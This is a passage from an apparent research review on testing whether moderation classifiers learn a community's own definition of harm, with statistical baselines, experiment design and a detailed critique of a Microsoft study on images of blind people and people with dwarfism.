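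The objection is strong against anyone who hopes to avoid a common rule altogether, but weaker against recording the disagreement and using it when deciding. A moderator can put a divisive post behind a warning or ask colleagues for a second opinion. A platform could automatically remove posts that meet both definitions of antisemitism and have people review those that meet only one. In the forum for disabled people, a moderator who knew that changing one juror would reverse the verdict on "fellow cripples" would have good reason to read the post before removing it.

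## How to test whether a classifier has learned a definition

The four views differ on what a classifier needs in order to apply a community's definition of harm, and experiments can settle part of that dispute. Suppose a forum fine-tunes a model on 200 of its moderators' decisions, and the model's F1 on other posts rises from 0.40 to 0.60. That gain alone wouldn't show that the model had learned the forum's definition, because it could have other causes. The model may only have become stricter. It may have learned to answer "safe" or "unsafe", as the software requires, if it used to give long answers instead. It may have memorised topics, and now flag any post on a subject that often led to removals. And if most of the harmful posts in the test are threats that every policy prohibits, the whole improvement may have come from those. An experiment has to rule out all of these explanations.

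### What a classifier can score without learning anything

Suppose a share p of the test items is harmful, and a classifier flags a share q of all items at random. Harmful items then make up a share p of what it flags, so its precision is p. It catches a share q of the harmful items, so its recall is q. Its expected F1 is therefore about:

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

If it flags items at the same rate as the labellers did, q equals p and F1 = p. If it flags everything, q is 1 and F1 = 2p / (1 + p).

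| Share of harmful items (p) | F1 of random labels | F1 of flagging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.55 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.837 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved that a classifier with no information about the items does best by flagging all of them, because its F1 always rises with q, the share of items it flags. Flach and Kull, in *Precision-Recall-Gain Curves*, conclude that the baseline to beat is flagging everything, not random labelling. They also point out that a classifier scores below this baseline if either its precision or its recall is below p, the share of items that are harmful, however good the other is.

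Beating random labels therefore proves little. The shares 0.32 and 0.375 come from the blind and dwarfism collections used by Xu and colleagues, who included random labels as a baseline. On the blind images, any F1 between 0.32 and 0.48 beats random labels but is worse than flagging everything. One of the highest scores on those images, 0.49, came from a model with recall 1.00 and precision 0.32, so it flagged practically every image.

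Tuning a classifier for F1 can be enough to make it flag every image. Lipton and colleagues showed that if a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximises F1 is half the F1 it achieves. A classifier that gives every blind image a 32% chance of being harmful can reach an F1 of at most 0.48, so its best threshold is 0.24 and it flags them all. This shows up in precision and recall, so researchers should publish both alongside F1.

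Flach and Kull also offer a way to compare scores from tests with different shares of harm. Their F1 gain is (F1 − p) / ((1 − p) × F1), where p is the share of harmful posts. It is 0 when F1 equals p, 0.5 for flagging everything and 1 for a perfect classifier. Gemini's F1 of 0.92 on Bluesky's already moderated posts becomes a gain of 0.55, barely above the 0.5 for flagging everything, while its F1 of 0.60 on random posts becomes a gain of 0.98. But when harm is rare, even a poor classifier can get a high gain. Bluesky's own system has a gain of 0.90 on the random posts, though it missed nearly nine in ten of the harmful ones.

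### Items on which the definitions differ

A classifier needs a separate score on the items where a forum's rules and a generic policy differ. If they differ on only 50 of 1,000 posts, a classifier that applies the generic policy perfectly will still be right on 95% of the posts, and someone who looked only at the overall score could conclude that it had learned the forum's rules. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a test set of 50,000 notes in which a policy change altered 10,000 labels, so a classifier that was still applying the old policy could label 80% of the notes correctly.

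The test should include both items that only the community prohibits and items that only the generic policy prohibits. A forum might prohibit plot spoilers, which the generic policy allows, and allow a reclaimed word, which the generic policy prohibits. If a test has equal numbers of each kind, a classifier that flags everything or nothing gets 50% right. Making a classifier stricter improves its accuracy on the spoilers but reduces it on the reclaimed words. If a guideline only adds prohibitions, as the blind guideline mostly does, near misses (allowed items that resemble prohibited ones) can replace the second group. For example, a picture of a blindfolded athlete, which the guideline allows, could be paired with one of a blindfolded leatherworker, which it prohibits.

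Labelling errors are a particular problem when testing a classifier on items where the definitions differ. Suppose the definitions differ on 5% of items and the community's labellers make random mistakes on 5% of all items. Among 1,000 items, about 48 real differences will be labelled correctly, and about 48 mistakes will look like differences. Half of the apparent differences would be errors, and a classifier that had learned the definition perfectly would seem to fail on them. A second person should check every apparent difference before it enters the test.

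Each prohibition and exception also needs several test items of its own. Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the passages of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions on moderated posts, and Gemma 4 never cited about half of the 177 rules. The posts may not have raised those rules, in which case the test didn't measure whether the model can apply them. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that partly addresses this problem. It sorts images into 256 visual groups, measures how many groups a test set includes, and sends specialists the images that least resemble those already in the set. This finds unfamiliar images, but a person still has to check for untested rules.

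### New prompts and threads

An image generator often draws similar pictures when it receives the same prompt twice. If one picture is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can classify the second correctly by recognising the scene, such as a workshop, without learning the definition, such as what counts as an eye covering. Images from the same prompt should therefore go in the same set, as should comments from the same thread. Xu and colleagues tested their models only on images from prompts not used in training.

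Even with new prompts, a classifier can score well by relying on resemblance to the training items. A simple way to check for this is to give each test item the label of the most similar training item. On the dwarfism images, this method had an F1 of 0.70 without using any guideline, compared with 0.55 for flagging everything. A fine-tuned model that scores 0.70 on such a test may have learned little more than which images look alike.

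### How well people agree

A classifier that scores 0.75 may do as well as the community's own experts, even though some classifiers reach 0.9 on general harms. When Xu and colleagues compared their experts' labels, one expert's labels had an F1 of 0.77 against another's for the blind images and 0.98 for the dwarfism images. A classifier with 0.75 would be almost as good as another expert on the blind images and much worse on the dwarfism images.

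A classifier can exceed this practical ceiling. Two experts agreed on 84% of the blind images. If their errors were independent and equally common, each was wrong about 9% of the time, and a classifier that was always right would agree with either expert on about 91% of images. If a classifier's agreement is much higher than 91%, the researchers should check whether test items leaked into its training data or whether it has learned one labeller's habits.

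High agreement among labellers doesn't prove that the labels are right, either. Sighted crowd workers might all agree that the picture of the leatherworker is harmless. At Pinterest, Tian and colleagues therefore measure how consistent labellers are with each other separately from how often they match specialists' labels on a set of items. If labellers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding of the policy. If they disagree with each other, the policy may be ambiguous or their training may have failed.

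### Changing the labels

Almost any labels can improve a model by teaching it the answer format and roughly how often to flag. To separate this effect from what the model learns from the community's knowledge, researchers can train copies of the same model on the same items with other people's labels. Suvarna and colleagues did this with a Llama model whose accuracy was 64.3% before training. Accuracy rose to 75.2% with labels from members of the targeted groups and to 72.3% with outsiders' labels, so most of the improvement didn't depend on who did the labelling.

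A stronger control is to shuffle the community's labels among the items before training. The shuffled set has as many "unsafe" labels as the real one, but they are unrelated to the content. If a model trained on it improves as much as one trained on the real labels, the improvement came from learning the answer format or how often to answer "unsafe".

Researchers need several training runs to tell whether the community has enough labels. They can train on 50, 100, 200 and 400 items, adding to the previous set each time, and compare the classifier's accuracy at each size. The share of harmful items should stay constant so that a change in the classifier's strictness doesn't distort the comparison. If accuracy jumps after the first few dozen labels and then stays flat, that suggests the model picked up the format or recognised a familiar idea. A steady rise suggests that it is still learning,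 as in Suvarna and colleagues' experiment, where accuracy rose when the training data grew from a quarter of the items to half, and again with all 6,153. If accuracy levels off well below the experts' agreement, more labels of the same kind probably won't help.

### Changing the policy and checking the reasons

Chakrabarti and colleagues distinguish between interpreting a policy and only memorising one. A policy-flip test shows which a model does by pairing one image with two policies that require opposite answers. In *PolicyShiftGuard*, a model gets credit only if it judges the image correctly under both policies. A model that ignores the policy scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25%. One specialised classifier had an average F1 of 0.59 but a pair score of only 3%, so it must nearly always have given the same answer under both policies.

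Researchers can reverse one rule of a community guideline at a time, for example by allowing virtual-reality headsets. A fine-tuned model that still flags headsets has stored the old rule in its parameters. It has learned the community's original definition, which may be enough for a community whose rules rarely change. This test shows whether a model applies the policy it is given, which matters most to people who want to govern by written policy.

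A model can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason, such as flagging the leatherworker because of the knife. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o list the harms that each model's explanation mentioned, then checked whether the list fitted the verdict. One model had an F1 of 0.47, but its explanations fitted its verdicts only 13% of the time. A good fit is weaker evidence than a bad one, because models can produce plausible reasons after the fact. Stronger evidence would be the model naming the same rule as the expert, or changing its verdict after someone edits the bandana out of the picture.

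### A sample at natural frequency

Researchers usually enrich their tests with harmful items because random posts contain so few. *HateDay* (2024) compared common tests of hate speech detection with randomly drawn posts from Twitter and found that the tests largely overestimate real performance. Part of the reason is that precision falls when harm is rare, as it would for LlavaGuard and the SLM-Mod classifiers in real traffic. If a classifier has recall r and wrongly flags a share f of harmless items, its precision is:

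precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

The formula holds only if the harmless items in the test resemble ordinary harmless posts. If many of them are near misses, the false alarm rate on ordinary posts may be lower than in the test, so it can be measured only on a random sample of posts.

Such a sample may have to be very large. *NaijaHate* (2024) describes a random sample of about 30,000 Nigerian tweets, of which annotators labeled only 0.16%, or about 48, as hateful. To estimate a recall of 0.75 with a standard error of 5 percentage points, researchers need about 75 harmful items. Finding that many takes about 2,800 posts at the 2.7% rate on Bluesky and 47,000 at the rate in the Nigerian sample. Estimating precision takes less labeling, because people need to label only a sample of what the classifier flagged.

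### A model experiment

An experiment that combines these elements could compare five versions of the same model. Using one model throughout matters because comparing a small fine-tuned model with a large prompted one changes both the model's size and the way it is adapted.

| Version | Policy in the prompt | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Generic policy | The platform's general policy | None |
| Written guideline | The community's guideline | None |
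| In-context examples | The community's guideline | Ten typical items in the prompt, labelled by experts |
| Expert labels | The community's guideline | Fine-tuning on 400 items labelled by experts |
| Crowd labels | The community's guideline | Fine-tuning on the same 400 items, labelled by crowd workers |

The crowd workers should read the guideline before they label. Otherwise, the model trained on expert labels might score higher only because the crowd workers didn't know the rules. If both groups have read the guideline and that model still scores higher, the experts probably know something that the guideline doesn't convey. Different experts should label the training and test items, so that the model can't score higher by learning one person's habits. The researchers should also fine-tune a sixth copy of the model on shuffled expert labels as a control.

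The main test has 600 items on which the two definitions differ, 300 that are harmful only under the first and 300 only under the second, with no more than one item from any thread or prompt. Three experts label each item, and the researchers use the majority label but keep the individual ones. Since the definitions may differ on only a few per cent of ordinary posts, the researchers have to search for these items and ask members to suggest some. They use a separate random sample of 3,000 posts to measure how often the definitions differ in practice and how many false alarms each version raises.

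The standard error of an accuracy a on n items is √(a(1 − a)/n). At 75% accuracy on 600 items, it is 1.8 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 71.5% to 78.5%. When two versions judge the same items, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 20% of the test, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.20/600), also 1.8 points, and the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points. Smaller differences are easy to overinterpret. In Suvarna and colleagues' test, the gap between training on in-group labels and training on everyone's combined labels was about two of 669 posts.

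Fine-tuning adds uncertainty because results depend on which items are in the training set and on random choices during training. The researchers should repeat each fine-tuning run, perhaps five times with different selections of items. If accuracy typically varies by 3 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between expert and crowd labels rises to about 2.6 points, and the experiment can reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

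| Result | View it favours |
|---|---|
| No version beats 50% on the 600 items, or the definitions almost never differ in the random sample | One general definition |
| The written guideline comes close to the experts' agreement, and labels add little | A written community policy |
| Expert labels clearly beat the guideline, the in-context examples and the crowd labels | Training on the community's own labels |
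| Expert and crowd labels do equally well, and both beat the guideline alone | A written policy, with outsiders labelling training data from it |
| Experts often split, and the best version depends on whose labels count as correct | Preserving disagreement |

If every version of the classifier failed to learn the community's definition, that would be only a practical reason to use a general one. A better model might succeed a year later, and a harm that is rare across a whole platform may still be common in pictures of one group. If in-context examples worked as well as fine-tuning, the classifier would need the community's labels but no further training, and the community could change its definition by replacing a few examples.

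The experts would make about 5,200 judgements, including one for each random post. At 30 seconds each, that would take about 43 hours, much of it spent looking at offensive material. A smaller community could drop the random sample and test only 150 items. It could then reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more, but that may be enough to find out whether its guideline works at all.

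## A test with two disability communities

Xu and colleagues at Microsoft published the closest thing to such an experiment in July 2026. They used AI-generated pictures of blind people and people with dwarfism to compare four ways of adapting a model: a written guideline, in-context examples, a list of yes-or-no questions, and fine-tuning. They concluded that general models fail to recognise what these communities consider harmful, and that adapting the models helps substantially. Their precision and recall figures are more mixed, because several of their best F1 scores are no higher than a classifier would get by flagging every picture.

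### The two guidelines

Disability experts on the project tested five families of image generators and grouped the recurring mistakes into six harms for each community. Two disability organisations then checked and refined the guidelines. Each guideline also describes what a picture may show. According to the blind guideline, for example, a blind person's eyes usually look typical, though they may be shut or unfocused, and a blind person may find their way by holding a companion's elbow.

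Three of the experts labelled the same 100 pictures for each community. Their published agreement figures are enough to estimate roughly how common each harm was in those pictures.

| Guideline | Harm | Share of pictures | Chance that a second expert marks it too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Distorted bodies | 11% | 47% |
| Blind | Deformed or robotic eyes | 0% | – |
| Blind | Eye coverings, except in sport | 11% | 82% |
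| Blind | Walking stick used to navigate | 2% | 0% |
| Blind | Guide cane held or placed wrongly | 6% | 78% |
| Blind | Braille devices or books shown wrongly | 9% | 72% |
| Dwarfism | No people | 0% | – |
| Dwarfism | No person with dwarfism | 33% | 94% |
| Dwarfism | Adult shown as a child | 2% | 22% |
| Dwarfism | Fantasy character | 0% | – |
| Dwarfism | Entertainer for non-disabled people | 0% | – |
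| Dwarfism | Woman or child with a beard | 0% | – |

The classifier's task therefore differed greatly between the two guidelines. In nearly all the harmful dwarfism pictures, the generator had left out the person with dwarfism, often by drawing someone of average height. A classifier could do well on these by learning to recognise dwarfism, without understanding the other five rules. The harms in the pictures of blind people were spread over five rules, several of which depend on small details such as how a hand holds a cane.

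Leaving out a person with dwarfism is also an unusual kind of harm because it depends on what the user asked for. A rule against it makes sense only when someone has requested a picture of a person with dwarfism, since a generator that keeps substituting other people erases the group. If the rule applied to every picture on a platform, it would prohibit any picture that doesn't show a person with dwarfism, including landscapes.

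Some of the rules may be aimed at older image generators. Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025) reports that Microsoft acknowledged in November 2025 that earlier versions of its generator had made people with dwarfism look like fantasy characters and depicted blindness with a blindfold. The experts found no fantasy characters in their 100 pictures of people with dwarfism, but eye coverings were still among the most common faults in the pictures of blind people.

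The rule about entertainers prohibits pictures of people with dwarfism performing for non-disabled audiences, so a classifier would have to determine who is watching. Thieme and colleagues describe a photograph of performers with dwarfism that the American dwarfism organisation chose as a good representation. The organisation's representative re-cropped it to include the audience, who were also members, so that viewers would see a community enjoying itself.

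### How the communities took part

The prompts for the pictures came from the project that Thieme and colleagues ran with the three disability organisations. A representative of each organisation worked on it three days a week for three months, under a paid contract. They were to collect 400 photographs of their community and explain why each one represented it well. The Kenyan organisation for people of short stature interviewed 57 people, and the American organisation consulted its board members and committee chairs.

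The representatives chose the photographs and gave the reasons, and GPT-4o wrote a prompt from each photograph and its reason. Xu and colleagues' description of the resulting 400 prompts per community as "community-written" is therefore only partly true. The dwarfism prompts also seem to come from only one of the two dwarfism organisations. The published examples use the American organisation's preferred term, "person with dwarfism", while the Kenyan representative preferred "people of short stature".

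The prompts describe respectful everyday scenes, such as a blind farmer tending crops or a person with dwarfism steering a boat. None was meant to provoke a harmful picture, so the faults came from the generators. The three generators, GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 Ultra and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, each made one picture per prompt, or 1,200 in all for each community.

### What general classifiers let through

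LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma 2 passed all 2,400 pictures. The experts found that 32.2% of the pictures of blind people and 37.5% of those of people with dwarfism broke the guidelines. This is good evidence of a gap in general policies, but not that the classifiers work badly, since they were applying the policies their developers had given them.

The exact percentages are less certain, at least for the pictures of blind people. After the trial with 100 pictures, only one expert labelled each picture. The disagreements in the trial suggest that each expert labels 9% of the harmful pictures of blind people as harmless and 9% of the harmless ones as harmful. If so, the true share of harmful pictures would be nearer 28% than 32%. The dwarfism figure is more reliable because the experts disagreed on only about 1% of those pictures.

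Label errors also limit how well a classifier can score. With the same 9% error rate, even a perfect classifier would have an F1 of only about 0.85 on the blind pictures. Xu and colleagues compare their results with the 0.9 reached on general harms, but no classifier could be expected to reach 0.9 on these labels, because the experts scored only 0.77 against each other.

### The guideline on its own

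The researchers then put each guideline, without examples, in the prompts of ten general-purpose models and five safety classifiers. They tested the models on 954 blind pictures and 1,067 dwarfism pictures. Six of the ten general-purpose models had an F1 near zero for both communities, as did LlavaGuard. GPT-4o did best on the blind pictures, with 0.35, and the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 did best on the dwarfism pictures, with 0.57.

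Flagging every picture would have scored 0.48 and 0.55 on the two tests, so by that standard the written guideline failed almost completely. In the blindness test, though, about 54% of the pictures GPT-4o flagged were harmful, compared with 32% of all the pictures, so it had picked up something of the guideline even though it missed three-quarters of the violations. Qwen's higher score on dwarfism is less impressive because it flagged about 74% of the harmless pictures as well as 89% of the harmful ones.

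GPT-4o's score on the blind pictures may also be too low because of how the researchers chose their training data. They used only pictures on which GPT-4o had agreed with the experts, and removed those pictures from the test. This excluded 45 harmful pictures that GPT-4o had identified correctly. If GPT-4o had given the same answers in the test, including them would have raised its recall from 0.25 to about 0.35.

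GPT-5's near-zero score needs a different explanation. Xu and colleagues suggest that strong general reasoning may not carry over to disability-specific harms. But a model that didn't understand the guideline would flag harmful and harmless pictures at about the same rate, so about 32% of the pictures it flagged for the blind community would be harmful. For GPT-5, the figure was about 1%.

The pattern continued when the researchers added examples to the prompt. GPT-5 then flagged about 440 of the blind pictures. Only 7% of those were harmful, compared with about 53% of the pictures it didn't flag. Reversing all its answers would have given an F1 of about 0.67 on the blind pictures, higher than any score the researchers reported on them, and about 0.73 on the dwarfism pictures. A model can't be this consistently wrong unless it can partly tell harmful pictures from harmless ones.

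A fault in the experiment seems more likely than a lack of ability. The researchers' software looked for a rating in each answer and, if it found none, searched for words such as "unsafe", so it may have misread some of GPT-5's answers. These scores are poor evidence that GPT-5 can't apply a community's guideline.

### Examples in the prompt

For the in-context test, the researchers added five labelled pictures to the blind prompt and two to the dwarfism prompt, each with a written reason. GPT-4o's F1 on the blind pictures rose from 0.35 to 0.50, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.46. That is only 0.02 above the score from flagging every picture, but GPT-4o caught nearly half of the harmful pictures while flagging only about 18% of the harmless ones. A platform could use a classifier like that to choose pictures for human review, whereas flagging everything would save reviewers no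 work.

The smaller models' scores rose, from 0 to 0.47 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 0.24 to 0.45 for Qwen 3B. But precision was only 0.37 for LLaVA and 0.33 for Qwen, so Qwen's flags were hardly better than chance. All the examples in the prompt were harmful, which may simply have encouraged the models to answer "unsafe". A fairer test would have included safe pictures too, especially near misses such as a blindfolded athlete.

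Examples helped less with dwarfism. GPT-4o's F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.37, but Qwen 3B's fell from 0.57 to 0.40. GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 with examples, 0.54, slightly below the score for flagging everything. Two examples may be too few to show a model what counts as harmful and what doesn't.

### Turning the guideline into questions

The question-list method breaks a guideline into yes-or-no questions, each with the answer expected for a safe picture. GPT-4o-mini wrote twelve for the dwarfism guideline. One asks whether the picture shows people with dwarfism, and the safe answer is "yes". Others ask about children's clothes on adults, magical backgrounds and beards. The model answers all the questions about a picture at once, and the picture passes only if every answer matches the safe one. The GPT models wrote their own questions, while the smaller models used a list that people had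 checked.

This worked well for dwarfism, and the models needed only the community's guideline, with no labels from the community. GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.78, with a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.66. The other three GPT models, including GPT-5, had F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.76. Flagging everything would have scored 0.55.

Xu and colleagues argue that the written guideline failed because the models' training had not given them community-specific notions of harm. GPT-4o's improvement from 0.19 to 0.78 casts doubt on this explanation, since the model had the same training in both tests and could usually tell whether a picture included a person with dwarfism when asked directly. It probably had trouble treating the person's absence as a safety violation when it had to judge the picture as a whole. If a community has a clear guideline, rewriting it as questions could therefore be worth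 trying before collecting training data.

The method was much less successful on the blind-community pictures. GPT-4o's F1 fell to 0.23. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.49, which the researchers report as the method's best result, but only by flagging practically every picture. Qwen 7B's F1 of 0.47 understates its performance. It had a precision of 0.53 and caught 42% of the harmful pictures, which made it nearly as good as GPT-4o with examples.

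A long list of questions makes false alarms more likely, because one wrong answer is enough to flag a picture. If a model answers each of twelve questions wrongly 3% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 31% of harmless pictures. GPT-4o flagged about 29% of the harmless dwarfism pictures. A community could reduce false alarms by dropping questions that a model answers badly, or by having a person check them.

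*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why blindness is harder. The researchers held workshops with ten blind and low-vision people in the UK to draw up yes-or-no criteria for pictures of a guide cane and a braille notetaker, an electronic device for reading and writing braille. The participants wanted the objects to look usable by a blind person and not to resemble things that sighted people use, such as wooden walking sticks. GPT-4o and a researcher working by hand then separately applied the criteria to the same 50 pictures of each object.

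GPT-4o's overall verdict matched the researcher's on 84% of the guide canes, well above the 60% it would have matched by rejecting every cane. It matched on 82% of the notetakers, but this was below the 92% it would have matched by rejecting them all, since the researcher had accepted only 8%. GPT-4o was especially bad at judging whether braille cells had a valid arrangement of dots, where it agreed with the researcher only 39% of the time. Johnson and colleagues found that many of its weakest criteria involved a specific shape or spatial arrangement, as the rules on canes and braille do. Rewording a criterion won't help much if the model can't detect details such as the dots accurately.

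The source of the questions matters too. When Johnson and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write criteria for a braille notetaker without the participants' help, it required a display for visual feedback, which a blind person couldn't use. Models that write questions from a community's guideline have fewer chances to make such mistakes, but someone who knows the device should still check the questions.

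### Fine-tuning on 90 and 40 pictures

The fine-tuning experiment most directly tests whether a few expert labels can teach a model a community's definition of harm. Xu and colleagues used LoRA to train four small models from the LLaVA and Qwen families. The training set for the blind guideline had 45 harmful and 45 safe pictures, and the one for dwarfism had 20 of each. Apparently only two of the six dwarfism harms had enough suitable examples to be included.

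GPT-4o wrote a reason for each label, and the researchers kept a picture only if GPT-4o's judgement matched the expert's and, for a harmful picture, it identified every harm the expert had marked. The small models therefore learned from explanations that fit the experts' labels, but the filter removed the pictures that GPT-4o got wrong, which are probably the ones where expert knowledge matters most.

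A classifier can label an image correctly for a wrong reason. In one published example, an image was generated from a prompt for a young boy with dwarfism on a park bench. GPT-4o correctly labeled it safe, but its explanation relied partly on the claims that nothing in the picture suggested a child and that the clothes were suitable for an adult. A model trained on that explanation could learn the rule against showing adults as children incorrectly.

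After LoRA, the best F1 was 0.48 for the blind guideline, from LLaVA 7B, and 0.59 for the dwarfism guideline, from Qwen 7B. The tables compare these scores with those of the other methods. The last column is estimated from the published precision and recall. The nearest-picture lookup copies the label of the most similar training picture.

Results on the blind pictures:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Harmless pictures flagged |
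|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Nearest-picture lookup | 0.45 | not reported | not reported | – |
| Guideline only, GPT-4o | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 10% |
| In-context examples, GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 18% |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 99% |
| Questions, Qwen 7B | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 18% |
| LoRA, LLaVA 7B | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 67% |
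| LoRA, Qwen 7B | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 64% |

Results on the dwarfism pictures:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall | Harmless pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.55 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Nearest-picture lookup | 0.70 | not reported | not reported | – |
| Guideline only, Qwen 3B | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.89 | 74% |
| In-context examples, GPT-4o-mini | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 53% |
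| Questions, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 29% |
| LoRA, Qwen 7B | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 38% |

On the pictures for the blind community, fine-tuning mainly made the models flag more pictures. LLaVA 7B flagged 76% of the harmful pictures but also 67% of the harmless ones, so it did little to distinguish them. Its F1 was the same as if it had flagged every picture. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning usually does better than examples or questions, but that conclusion depends on judging by F1 alone. Qwen 7B had an F1 of 0.47 with both questions and fine-tuning, but with questions it flagged less than a third as many harmless pictures.

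The training procedure probably encouraged this. Half of the training pictures were harmful, compared with about a third of the test pictures. The researchers also tried 16 combinations of training settings for each model and kept the one with the highest F1 on a separate set of pictures. F1 rewards a weak model for flagging most pictures.

Choosing by F1 may also have hidden a better result. The researchers report no consistent benefit from fine-tuning models that already had safety training, but training all the parameters of the smallest LlavaGuard model gave a precision of 0.43 and a recall of 0.46 on the blind pictures. Its F1 was just 0.44, but it flagged only about 29% of the harmless pictures, so it separated harmful from harmless better than any of the LoRA models. It was still well behind GPT-4o with five examples.

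Fine-tuning taught the models something about dwarfism, since Qwen 7B's precision of 0.52 is well above the 37% of pictures that were harmful. But the nearest-picture lookup did much better with the same 40 training pictures, so the small models were making poor use of their training data. The lookup simply compared pictures using CLIP, an older model that represents each one as a list of numbers.

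The lookup may not have recognised dwarfism either. The three generators differed greatly in how often their pictures broke the guidelines, and each probably has a recognisable visual style. A method that matched a test picture to another from the same generator could therefore do better than chance without detecting the harm. The experiment can't rule this out because all three generators supplied pictures for both training and testing. Testing on pictures from a generator left out of the training set would rule it out.

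### More training data

To find out whether the small models just needed more labels, Xu and colleagues reserved 402 pictures per community for testing and gradually added the rest to the training set, keeping equal numbers of harmful and safe pictures throughout. With 600 training pictures, the F1 for dwarfism rose above 0.8, compared with 0.52 for flagging every picture in this test. The F1 for blindness barely improved with comparable amounts of data.

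The dwarfism result is the study's best evidence for training on a community's labels. Training took 15 times as many pictures as in the main experiment, but it brought a small model to about the level GPT-4o had reached with questions. The model probably learned mostly to recognise one visible trait, so the result may not carry over to more varied definitions. The researchers didn't report how well the nearest-picture lookup would do with 600 pictures, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement required fine-tuning.

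The researchers conclude from the flat result on blindness that a shortage of data doesn't fully explain the low scores. That seems right for these models, and the low scores have several possible causes. The harmful pictures are divided among five rules, so each rule has fewer examples. Some rules depend on details that a small model may not see. The labels are also less consistent. In the trial, when one expert marked a distorted body, a second expert marked it less than half the time, and no two experts agreed on any picture of a walking stick. More labels of the same kind would repeat these disagreements. A useful next step would be to have several experts label a few hundred of the blindness pictures and train only on the ones they agree about.

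### A later test, and newer models

An overlapping Microsoft team tried a different approach in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (November 2026). Representatives of the three organisations each rated up to about 300 pictures on a scale of 1 to 5 for how well the pictures represented their community. The team then fine-tuned a separate copy of Phi-4-Multimodal, a small Microsoft model, on each representative's ratings. It tested the copies on 90 to 120 new pictures per community, made from prompts the researchers had written.

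The test used Kendall's tau to measure how closely a model's ranking of pictures matched the representative's. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Before fine-tuning, Phi-4 scored about 0 for all three communities. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.50 for the American dwarfism organisation, 0.35 for the Kenyan one and 0.22 for the Kenyan blind organisation. Ignoring ties, a score of 0.22 means the model put about 61% of pairs of pictures in the same order as the representative, compared with 50% expected by chance.

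Blindness was again the hardest case, even though the ratings came from a community representative instead of outside experts. An existing tool that only measures how well a picture matches its prompt scored 0.15 on blindness, and the difference between 0.15 and 0.22 could easily be due to chance. Some of the difficulty comes from inconsistent ratings. When a representative rated some of the blindness pictures again six months later, the two sets agreed only moderately (weighted kappa of 0.54). In some cases the representative had overlooked a fault the first time, such as a blindfold.

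The fine-tuned models were more useful as filters. When the team discarded every picture that a model rated below 4, 20% to 50% of the pictures that the representatives considered bad got through, as did 69% to 90% of the good ones. Phi-4 without fine-tuning let through at least 95% of both. The fine-tuned models could therefore tell good pictures from bad ones, whereas much of the improvement from fine-tuning in the earlier study did not reflect this kind of ability.

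The two studies measure different things, however. To protect the representatives in the later study, the researchers removed most pictures with blindfolds, fantasy features or no visible disability before the rating began. These categories include the most common harm in the dwarfism guideline and one of the two most common in the blind guideline. The later study therefore tests whether a model can learn which of the remaining pictures a community prefers, and the researchers warn that their models are not validated for detecting extreme harms.

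Neither study used a 2026 model as its classifier. Xu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Phi-4-Multimodal is from 2025. Newer classifiers accept custom policies more readily. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) introduces a 4-billion-parameter model for text and images. It had an F1 of 0.85 on prompts from two custom-policy benchmarks, but that is weak evidence of whether it can tell if someone is holding a white cane correctly. Gemini 3.5's success with Bluesky's written policy is a better reason to think that the low scores on the disability guidelines are out of date, since many of the Bluesky posts included images. No one seems to have published a test of a 2026 frontier model on these guidelines. Running both test sets would cost about $20 at the one cent per item that Gemini cost on Bluesky.

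## Whose labels the classifier should learn from

In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016), Waseem compared tweet labels from feminist and anti-racist activists with labels from crowd workers. The crowd workers were more likely to call a tweet hate speech, and classifiers trained on the activists' labels did better. Waseem counted the activists as experts because they knew about racism and sexism, not because they belonged to the groups under attack. The classifiers were simple and had to learn almost everything about hate speech from the labels. A current language model has a general idea of hate speech before fine-tuning, so the choice of labellers may now matter less, or only where a community's definition differs from the model's.

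### Members and outsiders

Suvarna and colleagues compared labels from members of a group with labels from outsiders. Their dataset, ModelCitizens (2025), has 6,822 posts about eight groups: women and Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people. They used Prolific, a website that recruits paid study participants, to hire 828 people living in the United States. Each post got six ratings, three from people in the group it was about (in-group annotators) and three from people outside it (out-group annotators), for a total of about 40,000. Annotators rated how toxic the post would be to the group from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a score above 3 as toxic.

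The in-group and out-group labels differed on 27.5% of posts, and the outsiders were usually stricter. Suvarna and colleagues call this "amplified harm", and it was especially common in posts about women, LGBTQ+ people and Jews. On posts about Asian people, however, outsiders more often missed harm that members recognised.

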